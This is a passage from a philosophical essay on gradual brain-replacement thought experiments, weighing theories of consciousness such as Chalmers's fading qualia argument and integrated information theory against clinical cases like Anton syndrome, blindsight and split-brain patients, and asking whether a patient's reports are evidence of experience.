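Bostrom then imagines gates that are less and less reliable, until their outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. A machine made of those gates is not running the program, even if by luck it goes through all the right states. Yet it would be arbitrary to pick a degree of reliability at which the whole experience suddenly disappears. The experience cannot disappear piece by piece either, because all the gates are equally unreliable. Bostrom concludes that partly unreliable gates produce a smaller quantity of the whole experience, perhaps 0.85 of one. There is less pain in the sense that there is less when one person has a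 headache than when two people do, though the headache hurts just as much.

In the operation, this could mean that at 50 per cent replacement the lamp looks as bright to the patient as ever, but there is only half as much of that experience. How things seem to the patient would not have changed, so there would be no such change to overlook.

Mogensen objects that this does not explain how the series ends. If every reduction in quantity leaves the quality unchanged, the finished robot still has some vivid experience, so it is conscious. If the quality stays the same until the last replacement and then vanishes, experience stops suddenly. Chalmers rejects that possibility, and Bostrom does not dispute this.

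Bostrom offers a possible answer to Chalmers's worry that a sudden loss of experience would require a break in the laws of nature. If the brain has n neurons and each replacement removes 1/n of the experience, the quantity of experience falls evenly to zero. But this requires accepting that someone could have a billionth of a vivid experience.

A more serious difficulty is that nothing in the operation explains why the quantity of experience would fall. In Bostrom's case it falls because the gates are unreliable, but the surgeon's devices are as reliable as the neurons they replace. Bostrom also assumes that a computer running the right program has experiences, so the finished robot should have the full quantity. He offers the idea only to show a gap in Chalmers's argument, and allows that Chalmers's conclusion may be right for other reasons. A defender of the biological view who wants to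 use the idea has to explain why silicon would reduce the quantity.

They also have to account for the patient whose visual neurons were replaced first. If silicon reduces only the experience it carries, this patient has no visual experience left and is wrong to say that the lamp looks bright. To avoid this result, the loss would have to spread evenly over the whole experience, which requires something like Mogensen's holism.

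### Integrated information and the wiring of the devices

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how strongly a system's parts affect one another. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain how to calculate it. The first step is to work out how probable the system's present state makes each of its possible past and future states. The second is to cut the connections between its parts and calculate how much of that information is lost. The connections can be cut in many ways, and Φ is the smallest resulting loss.

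A simplified version of Φ can be worked out for two lamps. Every second, each lamp takes on the state that the other had a second earlier. From the pair's present state, you can therefore tell which of four possible states came before it, which is 2 bits of information. If someone cuts lamp A's influence on lamp B, so that B goes on and off at random, only 1 bit is left. Cutting B's influence on A instead also removes 1 bit, so Φ in this version is 1 bit.

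If each lamp keeps its own state, a cut between them removes nothing and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero if A affects B but B never affects A, because a cut from B to A removes nothing. The theory therefore requires feedback loops, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains.

Many overlapping systems in one head could have some Φ, such as the whole brain, the cortex, and the cortex minus one neuron. A rule called exclusion allows only the one with the highest Φ to be conscious, and supporters of the theory call that system a *complex*. The rule also selects a scale, such as neurons rather than molecules. Moon and Pae point out that it is unclear what happens if two candidates tie. Systems that do not overlap can each be conscious, so a brain may contain minor complexes besides the main one.

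#### Same behaviour, different Φ

Two systems can behave identically but differ in Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that produce the same outputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, yet differ in how their parts affect one another. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a simple computer that stores and runs programs, and shows that it could simulate another system perfectly without having the same experience. In an example from *Only what exists can cause* (2022), four logic gates form a single complex. A 117-gate computer does everything the four gates do, but its Φ as a whole is zero.

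Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expect the same of a computer that simulates a human brain in detail. They argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others, so the hardware would probably break up into many tiny complexes with very little Φ, whatever program it runs.

But under the theory, as *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains, a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. So if the surgeon replaces each neuron with its own chip and connects the chips as the neurons were connected, the patient's experience might well survive. It would not survive if a single computer beside the table took over, as in Moravec's operation, though the patient would say the same things in both cases.

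#### Living tissue joined to a computer

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, considers a version in which an external computer takes over the neurons one at a time. Once it has taken over two connected neurons, it also simulates the connection between them. Shanahan concludes that Φ would fall gradually and be negligible by the end.

Counting connections gives a rough idea of how quickly the living wiring disappears. If the surgeon replaces a fraction f of the neurons at random, a direct connection survives only if the neurons at both ends are still alive. The share of connections left is about

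(1 − f)²,

which is 25 per cent when the monitor reads 50 per cent, and 1 per cent when it reads 90. Φ need not fall at the same rate, but it depends on those connections.

The living neurons and the computer affect one another, so a system that includes both could have some Φ. But if the computer is as poorly integrated as Tononi and Koch expect, the living tissue alone should have more. The exclusion rule would then leave the computer out of the complex, and the boundary signals would count only as outside input. At 50 per cent replacement, a patient who had lost neurons at random would have a much poorer experience, while one who had lost all the visual neurons would keep a densely connected half of the brain and have experience without vision. Both would wrongly say that the lamp looked bright.

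Supporters of the theory therefore have to accept that patients much like Joe are possible, and they may also have to accept sudden losses of experience. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the living tissue together has a Φ of 10 and one region within it has a Φ of 9. If a few more replacements reduce the Φ of the whole to 8.9 and leave the region's unchanged, the region becomes the complex, and the patient's experience immediately loses everything outside it. This loss would be as abrupt as those at the thresholds Chalmers dismissed, but less arbitrary, because a general rule determines where it occurs.

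Systems with very different Φ can behave identically, so Moon and Pae think the theory makes experience nearly irrelevant to what a system does. If so, it is a mystery what experience is for or how it could have helped anyone survive.

#### Should the hardware count?

The disagreement with functionalism is partly about what to measure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that a program's logic may be highly integrated when the hardware running it is not. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that treating pieces of hardware as the units is an outside observer's choice. From the system's own perspective, a unit might be a combination of hardware elements, such as all the memory cells that represent one neuron.

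*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies on the theory's behalf that Φ is low at every level of description, because even the simulated neurons affect one another only through underlying components such as the processor, which carries out its instructions one after another. This is a reasonable answer for a computer with one processor. It applies less clearly to a machine with a separate processor for each neuron, which would be close to the chips that the theory might count as conscious.

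### Would the patient feel detached?

In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) expect the patient to notice something. They think consciousness is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. An individual subject appears as a living thing that continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. In their view, replacing a neuron severs a segment of the patient's consciousness, even if the chip does the neuron's job perfectly. They suggest that the patient might experience growing *depersonalization*, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves and their bodies. The patient's thoughts would seem mechanical or foreign until experience ended, "leaving only a speaking automaton".

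They also predict that the patient's behaviour would stay the same throughout, which is difficult to reconcile with depersonalization. People with this condition can tell a doctor that their thoughts no longer feel like their own. If the patient in the operation did so, their behaviour would have changed. If the patient noticed the detachment but could not mention it, they would be in the same position as Searle's patient, who hears their own voice say the wrong thing. But when the devices match the brain neuron by neuron, the living tissue contains nothing extra that could be the new judgement that something has changed. The remaining possibility is that the patient never notices, but then it is misleading to say that their thoughts *seem* foreign to them, and the prediction amounts to experience fading unnoticed.

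Bekkers and Ciaunica make the conflict worse when they describe how to test the prediction. They write that a patient whose behaviour and self-reports were unchanged after complete replacement would count as evidence against their view. Yet they predict unchanged behaviour, which includes unchanged reports. They could avoid the contradiction by denying that silicon can do everything a neuron does, as Cao and Godfrey-Smith do. They could then predict that the patient would complain, and a real operation could test that prediction.

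Bekkers and Ciaunica cite amputees as partial support. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one person with an artificial limb compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an ordinary artificial limb does not send the nervous system the signals that the missing limb sent, so this is evidence about faulty boundary signals, not about perfect replacements. They also mention that amputees can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own if they see it touched at the same moment as they feel a touch. Rubber is not alive, so this suggests that the feeling of ownership depends more on the right signals than on the material.

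It is also unclear whether their view implies that the subject disappears. After the surgeon replaces the whole brain, the patient's heart, gut and skin are still alive and maintain the body's boundary. Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that a subject exists even in dreamless sleep, because the body's metabolism continues. They would need to explain why the same metabolism is not enough for a subject once the brain is gone.

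### The accounts compared at 50 per cent

The table compares what the patient undergoes at 50 per cent replacement on each account. The row for Mallah's shrinking experience assumes that only the living part of the brain has experience, as he suggests an opponent of functionalism might say. The row for Bostrom assumes that silicon somehow reduces the quantity of experience. On every account except perhaps Bekkers and Ciaunica's, the patient says that everything feels normal.

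| Account | Neurons replaced at random | All visual neurons replaced first |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged experience (functionalism) | Everything looks, sounds and feels as before | The same |
| Mallah's shrinking experience | Scattered parts of the original experience remain | Hearing and touch remain, without vision |
| Mogensen | Indeterminate whether the patient has the original experience; definitely no other | The same |
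| Bostrom | Half as much of an equally vivid experience | The same if the loss spreads evenly; otherwise no visual experience |
| Integrated information theory, with an external computer | A much poorer experience in part of the living tissue | Experience without vision |
| Integrated information theory, with chips wired like neurons | Possibly as before | Possibly as before |
| Bekkers and Ciaunica | Fading experience, with thoughts that may seem foreign | Visual experience severed; remaining thoughts may seem foreign |

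## Patients who are wrong about what they experience

Several of these accounts imply that a person can lose much of their experience, go on saying that nothing has changed, and believe it. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely in someone who is conscious, rational and attentive. But neurologists meet people who insist they can see when they are blind, or who confidently explain their actions without knowing the real causes. If such people are otherwise rational, they make it easier to believe in Joe, Chalmers's imagined patient who experiences colours as dim but calls them vivid.

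The comparison is imperfect because an injury changes the signals that the rest of the brain receives. Tissue killed by a stroke sends nothing, whereas the surgeon's devices send what the replaced tissue would have sent. This difference can make a clinical case stronger or weaker evidence about the operation, depending on the condition.

### Blindness that the patient denies

Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who had strokes in both occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex. She walked into objects but denied that she had lost her sight, and she invented details when she described her surroundings. Neurologists call this combination of blindness and denial Anton syndrome.

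*Anton syndrome* (Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues, 2022) describes a man of the same age who had had strokes in both occipital lobes and the brainstem. His eyes moved normally and his pupils reacted to light. Pupils can still react in this condition because the damage largely spares the front of the visual pathway (*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, 2026). He said that he could see, but he made no eye contact and did not blink at a threatening movement, and the doctors found a loss in all four quarters of his visual field.

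The syndrome is rare, and nobody knows why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (2014) favours the theory that damage to nerve fibres in the parietal lobes disconnects parts of the brain from one another. The toy brain's judgement module would then work properly but have no information that vision had failed.

If people can fail to notice that they are blind even when the visual cortex has stopped sending signals, a patient whose devices send all the right signals is even less likely to notice a loss. To that extent, Anton syndrome supports Chalmers's opponents. But it gives no reason to think that the operation would take any experience away. The woman lost her sight and walked into things because nothing took over the work of the dead tissue. Joe's devices do take over that work, so he could cross a crowded basketball court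 without touching anyone.

We also cannot be sure that these patients are wrong about their *experience*. Chalmers says only that they likely have no visual experiences. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, point out that people who go blind can still have visual imagery, visual dreams and vivid hallucinations. If the woman mistook a vivid image of the room for the room itself, she was wrong about her eyesight but right that she was having a visual experience. That is harder to believe when the visual cortex is badly damaged, but we cannot tell from her denial of blindness alone whether she was having one.

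### Is faulty reasoning to blame?

Chalmers says that "anything goes" in an impaired mind, and that someone who wrongly believes they can see might equally believe they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. He therefore distinguishes these patients from Joe, whose reasoning is sound.

This is convincing if people with Anton syndrome are confused in general. But suppose one of them can follow a conversation, remember her breakfast and check a restaurant bill, and is wrong only about her sight. One could still say that her ability to form beliefs *about vision* is impaired. If the false belief is the only evidence for that, though, any such error, including Joe's, would count as an impairment, and Chalmers's claim that unimpaired people are never badly wrong about their experience would be trivially true.

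Chalmers needs some sign of impairment other than the error, and he can point to the woman's brain, which works differently from a sighted person's, while Joe's works exactly like the original person's. According to Mogensen, Block would still call Joe's introspection faulty. The clinical cases do not settle the disagreement. They support Block to the extent that they show someone badly wrong about one aspect of their experience while reasoning well about everything else. But every known patient also differs from a healthy person in function, as Chalmers would expect.

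Healthy people make a milder mistake of this kind. If a picture disappears for a moment and comes back with a large object missing, many viewers do not notice, although they thought they were taking in the whole scene. Psychologists call this change blindness. Chalmers cannot blame impaired reasoning, because these viewers are rational and have no injury. But they see the change at once when someone points to it, whereas nobody could ever get Joe to notice that his colours are dim.

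### Neglect and blindsight

People with neglect ignore one side of space, usually the left after damage to the right side of the brain. They may leave the food on the left half of a plate without realizing it. Some patients notice an object on the left when it is alone but not when another is on the right. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, discusses a patient who reported only the picture on the right, even though the "unseen" one on the left activated the ventral pathway, visual areas that help identify objects.

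If this patient had no experience of the picture on the left, then activity in those visual areas is not enough for experience. Experience may also require something the injury disrupted, such as the passage of signals to the rest of the brain. The surgeon's devices would preserve those signals, so the case would not suggest that replacement causes a similar loss. If the patient did experience the picture but could not report it, then they had more experience than they reported, whereas Joe has less than he reports.

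Neglect supports one part of the case against Chalmers. People with neglect often do not complain of a dark gap, although we might expect anyone who lost half of their visual experience to do so. This makes it easier to accept Mallah's claim that experience could shrink without leaving a noticeable hole.

People with blindsight guess correctly about things they deny seeing, and experimenters compare their scores with chance. Someone who guessed at random whether each of 20 lines was vertical or horizontal would get 16 or more right in only about one in 170 such tests. A person who does so repeatedly must be getting some information from the lines.

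But they cannot use this information freely. Block (1995) cites an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel, which Lövgren (2025) also describes in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*. A thirsty patient had a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. When asked, the patient could say where the object was, but did not reach for it to drink.

Some of the disagreement about blindsight concerns what counts as seeing. *Consciousness and Criterion* notes that if any response of the nervous system to light on the retina counted, few people would doubt that seeing can happen without consciousness. People with blindsight may also have a very faint experience but answer "no" because they would not call it seeing. When they are made to guess, their scores don't depend on their willingness to say "yes", so they can score well even if their reports are cautious.

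Blindsight patients say that they see nothing, and the usual signals from vision have stopped. If we take their denials at face value, they are right about their experience, which fits Chalmers's view that experience and judgement normally go together. Blindsight also partly supports his opponents, because it suggests that a brain can process visual information without any experience of it, as they think a chip would.

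In a thesis on conditions of this kind, Fletcher observes that all of them impair a patient's ability to tell things apart, at least slightly. The absence from the medical literature of patients who lose experience but keep full function is weak evidence that they could not exist, because doctors discover these conditions when patients say something odd or fail at a task. Someone who had lost visual experience but kept every visual ability, including the ability to talk about what they saw, would pass every eye test and never come to a neurologist's attention.

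The same difficulty affects experiments on consciousness. Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?* covers a 2026 paper by Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Hakwan Lau and colleagues, who argue that common methods change how much information the brain can process as well as what people experience. They recommend studying blindsight and neglect because these conditions can separate awareness from perception and behaviour. If Fletcher is right, studying people with these conditions reduces the problem but does not remove it.

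### Two hemispheres and one voice

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and largely controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech.

Lövgren describes an experiment that the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry reported in 1974. A patient looked at a point between two screens, which hid her hands. The word "key" appeared on the left and "ring" on the right for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move her eyes. She said that she had seen "ring" and denied seeing another word. When the experimenter asked her to find the object with her left hand, she picked out a key, although a ring and a keyring were also there. When asked what she was holding, she said it was a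 ring.

Such patients may also explain actions that the speaking hemisphere did not start. In one experiment, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. The patient then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. When asked why, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, but the patient answered without hesitating.

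These mistakes happened because surgery had cut off the signals between the hemispheres. If a device had passed on the usual signals, the patient could have mentioned the snow, and Sperry's patient would probably have said "keyring". Gradual replacement preserves those signals, so it would not cause this kind of false explanation. But the experiments show that people can give a confident account of themselves from whatever information reaches the speaking part of the brain, without sensing that anything is missing. A confident "everything feels normal" is therefore weak evidence about what is happening in the rest of the brain.

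#### How divided is their experience?

Philosophers disagree about whether Sperry's patient experienced the words "key" and "ring" together. Lövgren argues that if she was a single subject, she did not. She could use each word, since finding a key by touch requires understanding "key" and is quite unlike a blindsight patient's guess. But she could never use them together. If she could, she would have said "keyring" or picked one up. Lövgren thinks the best explanation is that no single experience included both words.

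Tim Bayne and Chalmers argued in 2003 that access can break down without experience breaking down, so split-brain patients might still have a unified experience. This is hard to reconcile with the fading argument. If the patient experienced both words together, she was wrong when she denied seeing a second one, though nothing suggests she reasoned badly. Chalmers can reply that a cut corpus callosum is a functional defect and that Joe has no such defect. But he would still be allowing that a sensible person can have an experience and be unable to judge it correctly, and the fading argument relies on this being very unusual.

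Salisbury (2023) compares other answers in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence. Bayne counts one subject of experience, while Elizabeth Schechter counts two minds but thinks they can belong to one person. Salisbury defends the possibility of *partial unity*, in which a patient is one subject of experience whose experiences are not all joined together. For example, the patient might experience each word together with the same feeling of boredom, but not the two words together. Salisbury also thinks that whether to count one mind or two can depend on one's purpose. If so, there may also be no single answer to what "the patient" experiences halfway through the replacement.

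A more radical possibility is that the right hemisphere uses information without experiencing anything. Joseph Bogen, one of the surgeons who developed the split-brain operation, raised this question in a commentary on Block's work, published alongside one by Gamble (1997). If so, living cortex could do sophisticated work without experience, and defenders of the biological view would have to explain what this tissue lacked.

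### Did the surviving hemisphere already have a mind?

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove one hemisphere of the brain, usually to stop severe seizures. They have performed the operation since the late 1920s, and Blackmon notes that some patients later finish college and hold regular jobs. Doctors planning such surgery may use the Wada test, which puts one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes. They inject a barbiturate through the carotid artery on one side and give the patient language and memory tasks, then do the same on the other side after the first hemisphere wakes. The drug usually reaches only two of the hemisphere's three main arteries, so part of the hemisphere normally stays awake.

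Patients stay conscious when one hemisphere is disabled, but they do measurably worse on some tasks, and some later describe online what it was like to try to name objects. They are therefore poor examples of an unnoticed loss, but Blackmon bases an argument for many minds in one brain on them.

Blackmon reasons that to experience losing a hemisphere, someone must first experience interacting with it and later experience its absence, much as people experience losing a wallet by having it and then finding it gone. Whatever has both experiences must survive the loss, so it cannot include the lost hemisphere. The surviving hemisphere, or some part of it, must therefore have had experiences of its own before the surgery. The same reasoning applies to whatever would survive the death of a single neuron, so Blackmon's argument implies billions of minds.

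One objection is that the only mind belongs to the brainstem, which survives when either hemisphere is lost. Blackmon replies that all the planning in the prefrontal cortex would then be unconscious, which he thinks has no scientific support. He adds that one could also imagine dividing the brainstem and repeat the argument.

The wallet comparison is a weaker point. A patient might have had only one mind throughout, which depended on both hemispheres before the surgery and on one afterwards. The surviving tissue would still store memories of earlier experiences, so the patient could notice the difference even if that tissue had never had a separate mind. Blackmon's assumption that experience depends only on intrinsic physical properties does not rule out a single mind, because the surviving hemisphere changes state once the signals from the other one stop, and it might become a separate mind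 only then.

Replacing one hemisphere with a device closes this gap, because the device sends the living hemisphere the right signals to keep its state unchanged. A defender of the biological view may say that this hemisphere is now a conscious subject by itself and the device experiences nothing. If they also share Blackmon's assumption, they must say that the hemisphere was already a separate subject before the surgery. Blackmon's conclusion is therefore harder to avoid in the imaginary operation than in the real ones.

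### Living cortex that receives no signals

Surgeons can also treat seizures with a hemispherotomy, in which they disconnect a hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. They aim to separate it from the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Bayne and colleagues note that a few connections may remain. The patient is plainly conscious with the other hemisphere, but the isolated one cannot report anything.

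Scientific American describes several attempts to find out what happens in a surgically isolated hemisphere. A 2020 brain-scanning study of two young people found that activity in the isolated hemisphere was still organized into the usual networks. In 2024, researchers in Bonn reported the same for 26 people, some of whom had had the surgery up to 19 years earlier. All seven networks they looked for still appeared to be active.

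Such networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so they do not show that the hemisphere is conscious. In a study published in October 2025, researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 10 children before and after surgery, an average of 20 months apart. Slow waves like those of deep sleep dominated the isolated hemispheres. Anil Seth, one of the researchers, thinks the most sensible interpretation is that consciousness there is absent or reduced. The evidence is not conclusive, because slow waves sometimes occur in conscious people, for example during psychedelic trips. The state also differs from ordinary sleep in lacking the short bursts of activity that the thalamus produces.

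Experiments on smaller pieces of cortex are consistent with this. Bayne and colleagues describe recordings from slabs of cortex that researchers had cut off from the rest of the brain. A 10 by 6 millimetre slab produced only one burst of activity every 10 to 33 seconds, while a 30 by 20 millimetre slab developed a slow, sleep-like rhythm of about one wave a second.

If the isolated hemisphere is unconscious, living neural tissue with a good blood supply is not enough for experience. This is consistent with the biological view, which says only that such tissue is *necessary*, but it suggests that the tissue also needs the right input. A hemispherotomy removes that input and the replacement operation preserves it, so the slow waves are no reason to expect the remaining part of the brain to fall asleep as the devices take over.

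Bayne and colleagues suggest that supplying the missing input artificially, for instance by stimulating the neurons, might restore some form of consciousness to isolated cortex. They distinguish two roles that the thalamus and other deep structures might play. They may only help to *cause* consciousness in the cortex, as lightning may cause a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case, devices could replace them and the living cortex would remain conscious, even on a biological view. Or their activity may be *part* of what consciousness is. A defender of the biological view would then expect the patient to lose experience when the surgeon replaced those structures, even though the entire cortex was still alive. Recordings from the cortex would not show the loss, because the cortex would receive the same signals as before, and the patient would still say that everything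 felt normal.

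## What the report and the display prove

When a patient at 50 per cent says that everything feels normal, the surgeon has as evidence the patient's words, which are meant to describe experience, and the number on the monitor, which measures how much of the brain has been replaced. Drawing a conclusion from either about what the patient is experiencing is harder than it looks.

### What the percentage measures

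The monitor could count neurons, weigh tissue or measure how much of the brain's work the devices do, and these measures can give very different figures. If the surgeon starts with the cerebellum, replacing it will bring the display to about 80 per cent by neurons but only about 10 per cent by mass. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and although they move and speak clumsily, they are plainly conscious. So even on a biological view, a patient at 80 per cent by neurons might have lost very little experience. But if the activity of the thalamus is part of what consciousness is, a surgeon who started there might end all experience before the monitor reached 2 per cent.

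Function is harder to measure, because a brain's work does not divide neatly into shares. In the toy brain, the vision, judgement and speech modules must all work for the patient to say "I see red". If the surgeon has replaced only the vision module, the artificial share of function could be put at 33 per cent, because one module in three is artificial, at 100 per cent, because the device contributes to every sentence about colour, or at 0, because it produces no sentence by itself.

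There is no agreed unit for experience either. Half of a visual experience could mean half of the visual field, the whole field at half the brightness, or half as many distinguishable shades. Even with an agreed unit, experience need not decrease in proportion to the number of neurons replaced. When the surgeon replaces neurons at random, for instance, the connections between living neurons disappear faster than the neurons do. In the earlier illustration of Mogensen's account, the patient definitely keeps the whole experience until the monitor passes 20, and has definitely lost it once the monitor passes 70.

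### A true 60 and a false 60

Suppose Ana's and Ben's brains were in the same state this morning. The surgeon has since replaced 60 per cent of Ana's brain. Ben has had the sham operation described earlier, so his brain is intact but his monitor also shows 60. Each looks at their own monitor.

Ben may go pale, then say with relief that the lamp looks the same as before. If Ana's devices preserve function, she reacts the same way, and the surgeon cannot tell from their reactions which one has the artificial part. Showing each of them a zero as well gives four cases.

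| Share actually replaced | Number on the monitor | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | Calm; the lamp looks the same |
| 0 per cent | 60 | Alarm, then relief; the lamp looks the same |
| 60 per cent | 0 | Calm; the lamp looks the same |
| 60 per cent | 60 | Alarm, then relief; the lamp looks the same |

The reaction depends on the number on the monitor, not on how much of the brain has been replaced, and the same is true of complaints. People who expect a symptom often report one, so Ben might say that the lamp has dimmed slightly as soon as he sees the 60. Ana would then say the same, and a surgeon would be wrong to take her complaint as a sign that the silicon was failing, because the screen caused it. It would be wiser to hide the monitor before asking about the lamp.

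Ana and Ben each believe that most of their brain is artificial, but only Ana is right. Neither can check by introspection. They got the number from the screen, as a passenger gets the altitude from the pilot, and somebody has to look inside the skull to find out whether it is true.

### Putting the report into Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let E be the hypothesis that the patient's experience is unchanged, and let N be the normal report. Then

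P(E | N) = P(N | E) × P(E) / [P(N | E) × P(E) + P(N | not E) × P(not E)]

where P(E | N) is the probability of E given N. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose the surgeon starts out 70 per cent confident that experience survives. If the devices preserve function, the patient is certain to give a normal report whether or not it does, so

P(E | N) = 1 × 0.7 / (1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3) = 0.7.

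The surgeon should be exactly as confident as before, because the report is equally likely with or without the experience. Even if a nervous patient would say "normal" only nine times in ten in either case, the surgeon's confidence should still be 0.7.

It is not equally likely if the devices are faulty. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of a fault, and that a patient with faulty devices would give a normal report one time in ten. The chance of a fault after a normal report is then

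0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 0.024.

One sentence from the patient has cut the chance of a fault from one in five to about one in 40. Repeating the question may not cut it further, since a fault that makes the patient insist they can see will probably do so every time. A question about something else, such as the sound of a bell, is a better check. If faulty devices would pass this second check one time in ten, independently of the first, the chance of a fault falls to about one in 400.

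The report can therefore be indirect evidence about experience. Suppose that a fault would certainly cost the patient some experience, and that working devices preserve it with probability 0.7. Before the patient reports anything, the probability of unchanged experience is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. After a normal report it is 0.56 / 0.82, or about 0.68. More tests could bring it closer to 0.7, but normal reports could never raise it higher, because they can't settle whether working silicon devices preserve experience.

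*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes a rule for judging theories, and this rule would give the constant report more force. Experimenters infer a person's experience from behaviour, and a theory of consciousness predicts it from the workings of the person's brain. The theory does well if its prediction matches the inference. A "universal substitution" replaces the person with another system that gives all the same reports but for which all the theory's predictions change. According to the paper, the possibility of such a substitution is enough to falsify the theory before anyone runs an experiment.

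The fully replaced patient looks like a substitute of this kind for any theory that ties experience to living neurons. The patient still says "I see red", but the theory's prediction has changed from an experience of red to no experience. This mismatch shows only that either the prediction or the inference from the report to experience is wrong. Blaming the theory makes sense as long as reports are a good measure of experience, and a defender of the biological view thinks they stop being one when the living tissue is replaced. Since the normal report was certain to occur on that view too, Bayes's rule gives its defender no reason to change their mind. But they presumably rely on ordinary people's reports to test their own theory, so they still need a reason for trusting those reports that does not extend to the patient's.

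### Whose word counts halfway through?

Chalmers's fading argument requires that a halfway patient's judgements about experience be generally right, though it does not simply take patients at their word. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) found an "audience problem" in a test that relies on a patient in much the same way. Anyone who doubts silicon enough to want the test should have similar doubts about its result. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel applies this objection to Chalmers's argument.

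A fully replaced patient will say that they are conscious. Readers who believe the patient do not need the fading argument, which is meant for readers who are undecided. Undecided readers must already think that someone could say this without its being true. Chalmers then asks them to find it incredible that a halfway patient could be badly wrong about their own experience.

The patients run from 0, whose brain is intact, to 100, who has none of it left. Schwitzgebel compares two nearby patients in the middle, such as 55 and 60. Suppose that if patient 100 has no experience, 60 presumably has none either, while 55 may have a little. An undecided reader who doubts what patient 100 says should also doubt what 60 says. It is then hard to see why the reader should be confident about 55, who is nearly the same as 60 and uses the same words. The reader could extend trust in patient 0 up the series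 or doubt about patient 100 down it, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the set-up that favours either.

Insisting that introspection is never wrong would not help Chalmers. If that is true, an unconscious patient 100 is not introspecting, only producing sentences that sound like introspective reports. The reader will then wonder whether patient 55 is introspecting.

Chalmers gave a reason for treating the two cases differently in 1995, long before Schwitzgebel published the objection. He wrote that when all is dark inside, it may be reasonable to suppose that a system could be so misguided, because in a sense "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe, his halfway patient, does have experiences, so there is somebody to be wrong. This is a real difference between Joe and the robot, but it doesn't follow that someone with a little experience can tell how much they have. Similarly, a witness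 who saw only the last second of a car crash may still be wrong about everything that led up to it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose test Udell and Schwitzgebel were criticizing, had answered an early version of the worry. Schneider (2016) grants that engineers could build a "sham qualia chip" that falsely signals experience to the rest of the brain. But she thinks that systematically fooling people about their own vision would take a great deal of extra work, and that we would know about it because the engineers would have to do it on purpose. Schwitzgebel replied that he was not sure a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one.

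In this scenario, his doubt seems justified. The surgeon builds each device to send the processes behind introspection exactly the signals the tissue would have sent. If silicon has no experience, every such device is a sham chip, whether or not anyone intended it to be. Schneider can avoid this problem in a way Chalmers cannot, because she thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that real brain chips will be functional isomorphs, and if a chip isn't one, the loss of experience might be detectable.

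The fading argument still has some value despite the audience problem. A reader who gives a 0.3 chance to the loss of experience may never have noticed that such a loss implies either a patient like Joe or one of the stranger endings that other philosophers have proposed. On noticing this, they may reasonably decide that 0.3 was too high. They would then have changed their mind because of what the biological view implies about patients like Joe, without hearing any patient speak.

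Schwitzgebel prefers to argue for a similar conclusion without relying on introspection. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he and Jeremy Pober imagine at least a thousand species scattered through the universe, all of which cooperate on long projects and use complex language. If we alone were conscious, we would be suspiciously special, as if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. They conclude that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume we are not special in this way. This argument could raise a reader's 0.7, but it applies better to aliens than to the patient. The aliens' behaviour developed independently of ours, whereas the surgeon's devices behave like a brain because someone designed them to copy one.

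### A secret replacement

Shanahan imagines that the patient is Giulio Tononi, a convinced opponent of functionalism, and that he does not know about the operation. The external computer described earlier takes over Tononi's neurons, which according to his own theory leaves almost no experience. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. The twin still defends the theory, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious.

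Someone then shows the twin a scan of his own head. His biological neurons are inactive, and a digital simulation is producing everything he says and does. Shanahan thinks he has three possible responses:

- He can doubt the scan.
- He can stop claiming to be conscious.
- He can give up his opposition to functionalism.

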